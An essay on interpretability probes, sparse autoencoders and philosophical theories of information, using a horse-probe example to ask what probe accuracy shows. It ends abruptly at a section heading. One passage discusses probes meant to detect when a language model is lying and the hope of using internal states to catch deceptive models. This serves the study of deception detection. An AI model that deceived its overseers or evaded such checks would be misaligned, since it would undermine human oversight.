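# Do Probe Readings of Neural Network Activations Carry Information About Features?

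## What are a probe reading and a feature?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from one of those lists, while the network stays fixed. Probes are a standard tool in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have used them to look for parts of speech, the sentiment of film reviews, the state of a board game and the truth of statements. When a probe predicts well, they often conclude that the network represents the property. That conclusion is harder to justify than it seems, partly because different researchers use the same words for different things.

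### Activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position while processing one input. The positions are successive pieces of text in a language model and places in the picture in many image models.

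One can picture an activation of *d* numbers as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each neuron in the layer. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight. The dot product, $w \cdot h$, measures how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $w$. It is the sum of each number in $h$ multiplied by the matching weight in $w$. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

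Researchers look at directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share.

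### Training and testing a probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether a layer of an image classifier carries anything about horses. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

from an activation $h$. The weights $w$ pick out a direction and the number $b$ shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any number $z$ into the range between 0 and 1. The output $p$ is the probe's reading on that image, and it exceeds 0.5 exactly when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive.

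In an invented example, a layer has only two neurons, and a probe for horses has $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A photograph of a horse produces the activation (2, 1), so the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the reading is about 0.82. A photograph of a cow in daylight produces (0.5, 2), which gives a sum of −1.25 and a reading of about 0.22. A photograph of the same cow at night, showing little except a large dark outline, produces (1.6, 0.8). The sum is then 1.0 and the reading is about 0.73, so the direction fires even though the photograph contains no horse.

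The weights come from labelled examples. The researcher runs the network on a set of images, stores the activations, and pairs each one with a label: 1 for a horse, 0 for none. Training then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average cross-entropy loss, leaving the network itself unchanged. The loss on one image is $-\log p$ if it contains a horse and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not, so a confident wrong reading adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

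A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training images by accident, so it should be judged on images held out of training. Alain and Bengio did this throughout ResNet-50, another image classifier, using the large photograph collection ImageNet. Because ImageNet has many classes, they replaced the sigmoid with its many-class version, softmax($Wh + b$). A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the held-out images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The classes had become steadily easier to separate with a linear probe, even though the network was directly trained to make them linearly separable only at the final layer.

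A score like this depends on the probe and the probe's dataset as well as on the network and its training data, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research. Belinkov also describes what researchers had concluded from such scores. Some took good scores to show the "quality" of the activations, and others took them to show that information in the activations was "readable" or "extractable", often without defining these words. Some inferred from a low score that the property was absent from the activations.

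### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike a supervised probe, which finds only what its maker thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small two-layer network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each unit, or latent, and its decoder approximates the original activation from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but also pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, and the reconstructed activation is essentially the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

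With a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept, such as "horse", and training then finds a direction for it. Training a sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of latents, which the researcher names afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that make each one fire. Each name is therefore a hypothesis. If a latent fires on two hundred photographs of horses, "horse" is a reasonable guess, but a wider search may find that it also fires on a cow.

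An autoencoder may not have a latent for the property one cares about. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. Reconstructing activations with an autoencoder also loses a good deal of information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

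### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both assume that networks store properties of the input as directions. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the formulation that made it popular. If two properties have the directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the network encodes them together as $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$. The activation must be linear in the strengths, though the strengths themselves can depend nonlinearly on the input.

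A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use this to store more properties than it has dimensions, provided that few of them occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five rarely occurring properties in two dimensions, and the properties' directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one property is present, the activation also has a small component along the directions of others.

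*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every property a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some properties do. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For example, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

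One case in the survey involves a network that earlier researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black discs from white ones scored between 62% and 75%. Probes for distinguishing the discs of the player whose turn it was ("my" discs) from the opponent's ("your" discs) reached 99%. The two labellings match on one player's turns and are reversed on the other's. The same network can therefore seem mediocre or nearly perfect at tracking the board, depending on which property the researcher chose to label.

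### Two things called a feature

Interpretability researchers usually call such properties features, but they also call the directions features. Olah and colleagues propose that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that weights connect them, which makes a feature part of the network. Yet in the same essay they describe a family of neurons as "detecting the same curve feature in a different orientation", which makes the feature part of the image. Elhage and colleagues tend to use the word for properties of the input. They write of "features of the input" that directions represent, but then remark that curve detectors turn up reliably in vision models "and so are a feature". Alain and Bengio used the word for a layer's activations.

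Elhage and colleagues found it difficult to define a feature. They considered defining it as any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Defining it as a property that humans understand would exclude anything a network had discovered and people had not. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this was slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition. They call the units of an autoencoder "latents" because "feature" already refers to too many things.

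Using "feature" in two senses causes problems in cases like the cow at night, where the network mistakes a cow for a horse. If a feature is something inside the network, then "the horse feature is present" is true whenever the direction is active, even if the animal is a cow, so the sentence can't describe the network's mistake.

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams (2024) recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind have long used between a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activations, and the content might be a dog's head or a curve. With this distinction, we can ask separately what a network represents and which of its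 parts do the representing.

We can use "feature" only for a property of the input or of the world, such as containing a horse. The direction that fires is at most a vehicle, and its firing does not establish whether its content is *horse*.

### From a reading to a representation

The cow example comes from philosophy too. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a mental symbol that means *horse* and is triggered by a "deceptively horsey looking cow". The lecture notes *PHL471* put the cow on a dark night and credit the problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a symbol stands for whatever causes it, this one stands for horses and for cows on dark nights, so nobody has made a mistake, even though we would naturally say that someone mistook a cow for a horse. A direction in an image classifier raises the same puzzle, except that the researcher's probe may be wrong even when the network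 has not confused the animals.

Reports of probe results tend to leave all this out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2023 paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose probes predicted from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell said they were extracting the model's "internal belief" and called the paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes had often learned properties that only correlated with truth in the training statements and generalised poorly to other material. They also objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Better data might improve generalisation, but no test score could show that a state drives behaviour in this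 way. This matters in practice because many researchers hope to use a model's internal states to catch it deceiving people.

"The network knows there is a horse" runs together at least four claims:

- The feature is decodable: some probe can predict from the activations whether the image contains a horse.
- The reading tracks this feature and not a correlate of it, such as a saddle, a field or a large dark outline.
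- The network uses what the probe reads, so that removing it would change how the network performs its task.
- The network represents the feature: some vehicle inside it stands for horses, and if that vehicle fires for a cow, the network has got something wrong.

A good test score supports the claim of decodability, for inputs like those in the test set. It leaves the rest open.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) tries to make the concept of representation testable, starting from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. Harding gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on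 some input.

Harding requires that a representation be capable of error because researchers want to use representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly.

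Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They do not correspond exactly to the four claims. No separate criterion covers whether a reading tracks horses or something that accompanies horses. This matters because a direction that responded only to saddles would still carry information about horses, and the network might well use it to classify them.

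## What does it take to carry information about something?

Harding's first criterion for a pattern of activations to represent a property is that the pattern carries information about that property. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, and they disagree most about signals that are sometimes wrong, as nearly all probe readings are.

An invented example makes the definitions easier to compare. A researcher runs a probe for horses on 1,000 photographs and counts it as firing when its reading is above 0.5. Horses appear in 100 of the photographs, a base rate of 10%. The probe fires on 90% of the photographs with a horse (its hit rate) and on 5% of those without one (its false alarm rate).

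| | Horse | No horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Probe stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 firings, 90 are hits and 45 are misfires. When the probe fires, the probability of a horse is 90/135, or 2/3, even though the probe is right about 945 photographs out of 1,000. Misfires make up a third of the firings because photographs without horses are nine times as common as photographs with them, and a different base rate would change that share. When the probe does not fire, the probability of a horse is 10/865, or about 1.2%.

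Does a firing of this probe carry the information that the photograph contains a horse?

### Information as certainty

The strictest answer comes from Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of a book published two years earlier. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is F if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is F} \mid r, k) = 1, \quad \text{while} \quad P(s \text{ is F} \mid k) < 1.$$

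Here $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player hears that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. The message carries the information that the knight is on a particular other square if the player already knows it must be on one of the two, but not otherwise.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that with a lower threshold, such as 0.9, a firing could carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. For example, it might make it 91% likely that a photograph contains a horse and 91% likely that it was taken outdoors, but less than 90% likely that both are true.

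A probability threshold below 1, such as 0.9, would also conflict with Dretske's xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability of A given C can fall below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that A even though each link meets the threshold. A deep network is a long chain of such links, since each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

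The third reason concerns knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, knowing what was in the bag isn't enough to know that the ball is red. Dretske saw no reason to think it gives anyone the information that the ball is red, either.

Under this definition, information must be true. If it is certain, given the firing, that a horse is present, then a horse is present. Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

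The 45 misfires in the example therefore do not carry the information that there is a horse. The 90 hits do not carry it either, because the probability of a horse given any firing is 2/3. The silences do not carry the information that there is no horse, since they make that only 98.8% likely. A firing guarantees something like "a horse, or a thing that sets this probe off in the same way", and that kind of either-or content has caused philosophers a good deal of trouble.

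Dretske expected the complaint that hardly any signal could meet this standard, and he answered it using the example of a voltmeter. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could tamper with it. Engineers ignore these possibilities when they work out how much the pointer indicates about the voltage, because they have to hold some things fixed to measure how others vary. Dretske called the fixed background "channel conditions" and set the probability of their failing to 0. He admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

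Someone could defend the horse probe in the same way. Suppose all 45 misfires came from cows photographed at night. If daylight is a channel condition, then a firing in daylight makes it certain that the photo shows a horse, and a misfire on a cow at night counts as a fault in the channel, like a broken spring. But nights are common, unlike broken springs. If researchers may rule out whatever circumstances produce misfires, they can make almost any probe carry information.

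Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, raise a similar objection about doorbells. We can perhaps assume that the wiring works, but not that no child will ring the bell and run away. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, an early commentary on Dretske, had already called the demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to the wider project. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem. Alarm calls, facial expressions and tracks in the snow all leave some doubt, so under this demand none of them would carry the information scientists routinely say they carry.

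Cohen and Meskin, as Scarantino and Piccinini report, keep the link with truth but drop the demand for certainty across all cases. On their proposal, a signal carries information about a fact if the signal would not have occurred on this occasion had the fact been otherwise. Suppose the probe fires on a photograph of a horse in an empty field. It would not have fired without the horse, so the firing carries the information that there is a horse. A misfire on a cow does not carry that information, since the probe fired without any horse. This division is more sensible than Dretske's, but it's of limited help to a researcher who has only the reading, which may be the same in both cases.

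### Information as a raised probability

Scarantino and Piccinini ask for much less. A signal $s$ being F carries natural information about an object $o$ being G if

$$P(o \text{ is G} \mid s \text{ is F}) > P(o \text{ is G} \mid s \text{ is not F}).$$

Spots carry information about measles because people with spots are more likely to have measles than people without them, even though mumps occasionally produces spots too. The horse probe likewise carries information about horses, because the probability of a horse is 67% when the probe fires and only 1.2% when it does not.

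The inequality holds for misfires as well as hits, so a misfire carries information about there being a horse. Information *about* something differs from information *that* it is so. Scarantino and Piccinini agree that a ringing doorbell carries the information that a visitor is at the door only if a visitor is there. An ordinary doorbell carries the information that a visitor is *probably* there, even when children have rung it and run away, and that information is what leads us to answer the door. The disagreement with Dretske is therefore smaller than it appears. Dretske accepted that information about a thing comes in degrees, but was mainly interested in the all-or-nothing kind because he wanted to explain knowledge. Scarantino and Piccinini want to explain behaviour, and animals run from sounds that only probably come from predators.

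Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, distinguishes between A raising the probability of B and the degree of coincidence, which is how often B is present when A is. Suppose 70% of the photographs in a collection contain horses, and some direction in the network fires at random. Horses will be present 70% of the time it fires, but it carries no information about them, because they are just as common when it doesn't fire.

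Animals respond to this difference. In experiments by Robert Rescorla that Stegmann describes, a shock followed a tone 40% of the time and never occurred without it. Rats learned the association as strongly as the experiment could measure, and almost as well when the figure was 20%. But when shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, at 20% each, the rats hardly learned to connect the two.

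A correlation can also arise by chance. Dretske's thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not of yours, even if both happen to be 72°F, because only his room's temperature affects it. In 2007, the philosopher Nicholas Shea built a similar restriction into a definition of "correlational information", which Stegmann quotes. A signal R carries the correlational information that a condition C holds if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time, C is more likely when R occurs than when R does not. Scarantino and Piccinini want correlations that will hold in a range of future and hypothetical cases, but as Stegmann reads them, they do not require the correlations to have an underlying reason.

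This restriction is useful for probes because it requires researchers to state where the correlation is supposed to hold. In a collection of fifty photographs, the ones with horses may have a bluish tint by chance. A direction that responds to blue then raises the probability of a horse in that collection, but Shea would not count this as information. If the horse pictures are tinted because one photographer took them all with one camera, the correlation has a common reason and the direction does carry correlational information, though only within that photographer's work.

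Stegmann finds that these theories give, between them, three different accounts of signals that occur without the thing they usually go with. He calls such signals "wild tokens", and a misfire is one example.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that a sign carries information about its object only when the two are connected in the usual way. If horses usually cause the firings, a firing caused by a cow carries no information about horses. This rules out false information, but Stegmann thinks it undermines a theory based on correlation. Firings caused by horses and by cows belong to the same type, which is imperfectly correlated with horses. If only those caused by horses carry information, something other than the correlation must be responsible. Anyone who relies on the signal will also respond to both in the same way.

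Shea wrote that even the instances without C belong to the type that carries the information. Stegmann infers that a misfire would then carry the false information that there is a horse. Critics object because philosophers usually distinguish natural information from representation by saying that only a representation can be false. The objection also matters for Harding's criteria, which list the capacity for error separately from bearing information. If every noisy indicator carried false information whenever it misfired, almost anything that bears information would also have the capacity for error.

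Stegmann prefers what follows from Scarantino and Piccinini's view. On that view, a misfire carries the information that a horse is more likely to be present. This is true whether or not there is a horse, so the misfire is informative without carrying anything false. The drawback is that the information is rather weak, because even when there is a horse, a firing does not carry the information that there is one.

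Probability-raising is also a very easy condition to meet. Stegmann gives the example of vervet monkeys' alarm call for eagles. The call raises the probability that an eagle is approaching, but also that a feathered animal is approaching, that a two-eyed object is approaching, and that other monkeys are running into the bushes. Researchers who study these monkeys mention only the eagle, because they treat the call's information as the content of the mental representation it produces in the listener. Stegmann concludes that probabilistic theories show why such correlations matter to animals but do not always capture what scientists mean by "information".

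When the horse probe fires, the probability of a mammal, a tail, a saddle and a fence also rises. If carrying information about something only means raising its probability, the probe carries information about all of them, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the label "horse".

A signal may also raise a probability and still leave it low. If a signal raises the probability of a horse from 5% to 45%, as in a case Stegmann discusses, anyone who concludes from it that there is a horse will be wrong more often than right. Scarantino therefore recommends reporting both how far the signal moved the probability and where the probability ended up. In the horse example, a firing moved it from 10% to 67%. Dretske's definition combines the two, since it requires the signal to raise the probability and the probability to reach 1.

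### Can information be false?

Spots and smoke are natural signs, but other signals depend on convention. Scarantino and Piccinini take an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If an absent-minded driver rings three times on an almost empty bus, the rings still mean that it is full, and passengers who hear them receive false information. Scarantino and Piccinini call this second kind of information nonnatural and equate it with representation.

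Some philosophers deny that anything false can be information. Scarantino and Piccinini describe how Luciano Floridi defends Dretske's point about the decoy duck with a test. A male police officer is male and is a police officer, so the description splits into two claims. Floridi thinks "false information" does not split this way. The claim that the earth has two moons is false, but in his view it is not information about how many moons the earth has. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that Floridi assumes what he needs to prove, because anyone who thinks false information exists will say that the description does split.

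Floridi's other argument concerns a chemistry manuscript in which someone has replaced every true sentence with its negation. The manuscript has surely lost information, but if falsehoods count as information, it seems to contain as much as before. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that the original information is still lost and that its replacement is worse. The total amount of information is also a poor guide to whether any was lost, since a chemist would lose just as much if someone replaced the chemistry with an equal amount of true biology.

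These replies are convincing as a defence of the way people talk about maps, sentences and computer files, but they don't show that a probe's misfire is false information. Three rings of a bus bell can falsely mean that the bus is full because a convention gives them that meaning. A direction in an image classifier has no such convention behind it, so to say in the same sense that it carries the false information that there is a horse, one must first show that it represents horses. A statistical relation is not enough to show that. Cohen makes a related point about Dretske's definition in *Information and Content*. If the content of a state were just the information it carries in Dretske's sense, the state could never misrepresent anything, because whatever it represented would have to be true.

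Someone who says "the activations contain the information that there is a horse" could mean natural or nonnatural information. A probe can show that the activations carry natural information, but it cannot show on its own that they carry nonnatural information.

### Entropy and mutual information

Engineers have a measure of information that avoids the question of truth, and most technical work on probes relies on it. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 to study how well a receiver could reproduce a message sent over a noisy line. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable $Z$:

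$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6 bits. Whether one of the 1,000 photographs contains a horse is a much less open matter, since the answer is usually no:

$$H(Z) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For the feature $Z$ and the probe's output $R$ (firing or silence), it is

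$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R),$$

where $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the output. After a firing, a horse has probability 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. After a silence it has probability 0.012, which leaves 0.09 bits. The probe fires 13.5% of the time and is silent 86.5% of the time, so

$$H(Z \mid R) \approx 0.135 \times 0.92 + 0.865 \times 0.09 \approx 0.20 \text{ bits}.$$

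The mutual information is therefore about 0.27 bits. The probe removes more than half of the original uncertainty, even though a third of its firings are wrong.

When the probe fires, our uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 0.92. Before looking at the probe, we could be fairly confident that there was no horse, but after it fires we are much less sure either way. The fall in average uncertainty comes entirely from the cases where the probe doesn't fire, which are frequent and nearly always correct. A firing can still be strong evidence for a horse, because evidence against a confident expectation often increases uncertainty at first.

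The mutual information between two variables is zero only when they are independent. For a probe that either fires or doesn't and a feature that is either present or absent, it is above zero exactly when a firing raises or lowers the probability of the feature. For example, a probe that fires on all 900 photographs without a horse and on none of the 100 with one would be wrong every time as a horse detector. Its output would still have the full 0.47 bits of mutual information with the presence of a horse, because anyone who knew about the reversal could classify every photograph correctly.

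Harding uses mutual information to make the first criterion testable. A probe's average cross-entropy loss can never be lower than the uncertainty about the feature that remains given the activations. With the loss in bits, it follows that

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - \text{average loss},$$

where $h$ is the activation, treated as varying over many inputs. Suppose the horse probe gave a reading of exactly 2/3 whenever it fired and 0.012 whenever it stayed silent. Its average loss would be 0.20 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.27 bits about horses. They may carry much more that this probe can't extract. How much of it a decoder of some limited kind could obtain is the subject of a separate measure, usable information. A good probe thus sets a minimum, while a poor one does not show that the information is absent.

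Harding says that a pattern of activations bears information about a feature if some probe for that feature is successful, meaning that its average loss on test inputs is below a threshold. The threshold has to take the feature's entropy into account. If only 1% of photographs contained horses, the entropy would be 0.08 bits. A probe that ignored the activations and always gave a reading of 0.01 would have an average loss of 0.08 bits. That loss is low, but it would not show that the activations carried any information about horses.

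### The information in a single activation

Researchers often want to know about a single input, such as what information a network had when it classified a particular photograph. Mutual information can't be used for this, because it is an average over many inputs. Harding points out that asking for the mutual information between a property and one particular activation treats the activation as a variable that only ever takes one value. Learning the value of a constant removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is always zero.

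Dretske had also noticed that Shannon's quantities leave out the content of a particular signal, which is what he wanted to understand. We can average the amounts of information in the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but we can't average what the two messages are about.

Harding concludes that a single activation is informative only as part of a pattern and relative to some way of decoding that pattern. For example, the activation (2, 1) in a two-neuron layer is evidence for a horse only because of the activations that the network produces on other photographs, with and without horses. A probe is one way to use that pattern.

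One way to measure the contribution of a single signal is to take mutual information apart. Scarantino recommends the quantity

$$\log_2 \frac{P(z \mid r)}{P(z)},$$

which is positive when the signal $r$ makes the state $z$ more likely and negative when it makes it less likely. A firing of the horse probe counts in favour of a horse by $\log_2(0.667/0.1)$, or 2.74 bits, and against there being no horse by 1.43 bits. If we evaluate the quantity each time for the state that actually obtains, we get the following:

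| Outcome | Photographs | Bits in favour of the actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 90 | +2.74 |
| Misfire | 45 | −1.43 |
| Miss | 10 | −3.11 |
| Correct silence | 855 | +0.14 |

The average over all 1,000 photographs is 0.27 bits, which is again the mutual information. A misfire contributes a negative value, because the firing makes what the photograph actually shows less probable. Errors therefore reduce the mutual information, but it can still be positive. The value for each photograph also depends on the whole collection, since the probabilities in the formula come from all 1,000 photographs.

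Harding proposes a different measure for a single activation. Let $h(s)$ be the activation on an input $s$, and let $g$ be a successful probe that assigns a probability to each possible label. The information that the activation bears about the property, relative to that probe, is

$$-H(g(h(s))),$$

the entropy of the probe's prediction with a minus sign in front. For two labels, such as "horse" and "no horse", the value runs from −1 bit, when the probe gives each label a probability of one half, up to 0, when it gives one of them a probability of 1. The more certain the prediction, the more information the activation counts as bearing.

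The table below applies Harding's measure to the two-neuron probe from the beginning. The misfire on the cow at night scores lowest, but only because the probe was less sure about it. Suppose another cow, which looks even more like a horse in the dark, produces the activation (3.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 5.25 − 0.25 − 1 = 4, so the reading is 0.98. This activation scores −0.13 bits, far higher than the photograph of the actual horse. Any photograph of a real horse with a reading of 0.98 would get the same score.

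| Photograph | Reading | Harding's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.82 | −0.69 |
| Cow in daylight | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Cow at night | 0.73 | −0.84 |
| Second cow at night | 0.98 | −0.13 |

The formula does not include the true label, and Harding says explicitly that the measure does not depend on whether the prediction is close to that label. Harding left the label out deliberately, because he needs the measure for a test that has to cover the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The test checks whether a network uses the information in an activation. It involves editing the activation so that suitable probes become less certain, then seeing whether the output gets worse.

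The first detailed theory of the information in sentences, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in 1952, provides a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains that they treated a sentence as more informative the less likely it was to be true, and accepted that a false sentence could be "highly informative". They also accepted that a contradiction, which has no chance of being true, carries infinite information. Floridi developed his own theory partly to avoid that result, but he too allows something false to be informative. Suppose a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false, and so not information by Floridi's standard, but it is more informative than the true statement that there will be between 100 and 200.

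A confident misfire is informative in this weaker sense because it gives a firm answer, even though the answer is wrong. Harding's measure captures how confident the probe's reading is, and a reading can be confident without depending on the activation. If horses appear in 10% of photographs, a probe that always gave a reading of 0.1 would score −0.47 bits on every input. That is better than the two-neuron probe scored on the real horse, yet the constant readings would have no mutual information with the presence of horses. Harding excludes such probes by applying the measure only to successful ones. Whether a confident reading on one photograph should count as information therefore depends on how the same probe has done on many others.

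## Does an activation tell us more than the input already did?

A probe's average loss over many inputs gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and a feature. The short algebraic derivation of this bound explains why some researchers argued for the strongest possible probes, while others decided that mutual information was the wrong thing to measure.

### Why the loss gives a lower bound

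Take all the inputs that produce a particular activation $h$. Let $p(z \mid h)$ be the true probability of the label $z$ among them, and $q(z \mid h)$ the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's average loss on these inputs is

$$-\sum_z p(z \mid h)\log_2 q(z \mid h) = -\sum_z p(z \mid h)\log_2 p(z \mid h) + \sum_z p(z \mid h)\log_2\frac{p(z \mid h)}{q(z \mid h)}.$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities depart from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. (This follows from the fact that $\ln t \leq t - 1$ for every positive $t$: put $t = q/p$, multiply by $p$ and add up over the labels.)

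Averaging over all activations gives

$$\text{average loss} = H(Z \mid h) + \text{average divergence}.$$

Since the mutual information is $H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, it equals $H(Z)$ minus the average loss plus the average divergence. Nobody can observe the divergence, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - \text{average loss}.$$

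The horse probe gave a bound of 0.27 bits when its reading for every firing was 2/3, the true share of horses among the firings. If an overconfident version gives 0.9 instead, its average loss on the firings rises from 0.92 bits to 1.21, and the bound falls to 0.23 bits, although the activations are unchanged.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) divided the loss into the entropy of the labels, the mutual information and the probe's own error.

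Every probe gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the feature, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the highest bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, therefore concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. The usual advice was to use simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between these in terms of mutual information. A probe can predict well on new inputs only if the activations hold the information it needs.

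### The data-processing inequality

A network computes its activation from the input, $h = f(x)$, usually without any randomness. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that such a computation cannot add information about a feature:

$$I(Z;f(x)) \leq I(Z;x).$$

Anyone who has the photograph can run the network on it to get the activation, so they can predict anything from the photograph that they could predict from the activation.

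Processing can lose information, though. If a layer produced the same activation for a photograph of a horse and one of a cow, no probe on that layer could tell them apart. But if no two inputs share an activation, then the activation settles which input produced it. One could in principle work backwards from the activation to the input, and the inequality applies to that step too:

$$I(Z;x) \geq I(Z;f(x)) \geq I(Z;f^{-1}(f(x))) = I(Z;x).$$

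The two ends are the same quantity, so the activation carries exactly as much information as the input.

The inequality also applies from one layer to the next. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that if each layer depends only on the one before, a feature decodable at a late layer is also decodable at every earlier one. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful decoder might identify objects from the retina's signals, but that would not mean the retina recognizes objects.

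Pimentel and colleagues applied the argument to BERT, an early language model that computes an activation for each word from the whole sentence. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, because there are vastly more possible activations than sentences. If so, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and a researcher knows before probing that the information is there. They concluded that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but not about the activations.

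For many models, we no longer have to assume that each prompt produces a unique activation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right language models that include GPT-2 and Llama. Under standard random initialization and training, different prompts produce different activations at the last position with probability 1. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested.

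Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations at a single layer. Each prompt was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and recovery took 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last position alone is enough in principle, but they left an efficient method for that case to future work. They write that if a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing".

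The proof does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem. The proof also assumes that the network's nonlinear functions are smooth. Many image classifiers instead use a function that turns every negative number into zero, so two photographs could in principle produce the same activation.

### BERT against a simple control

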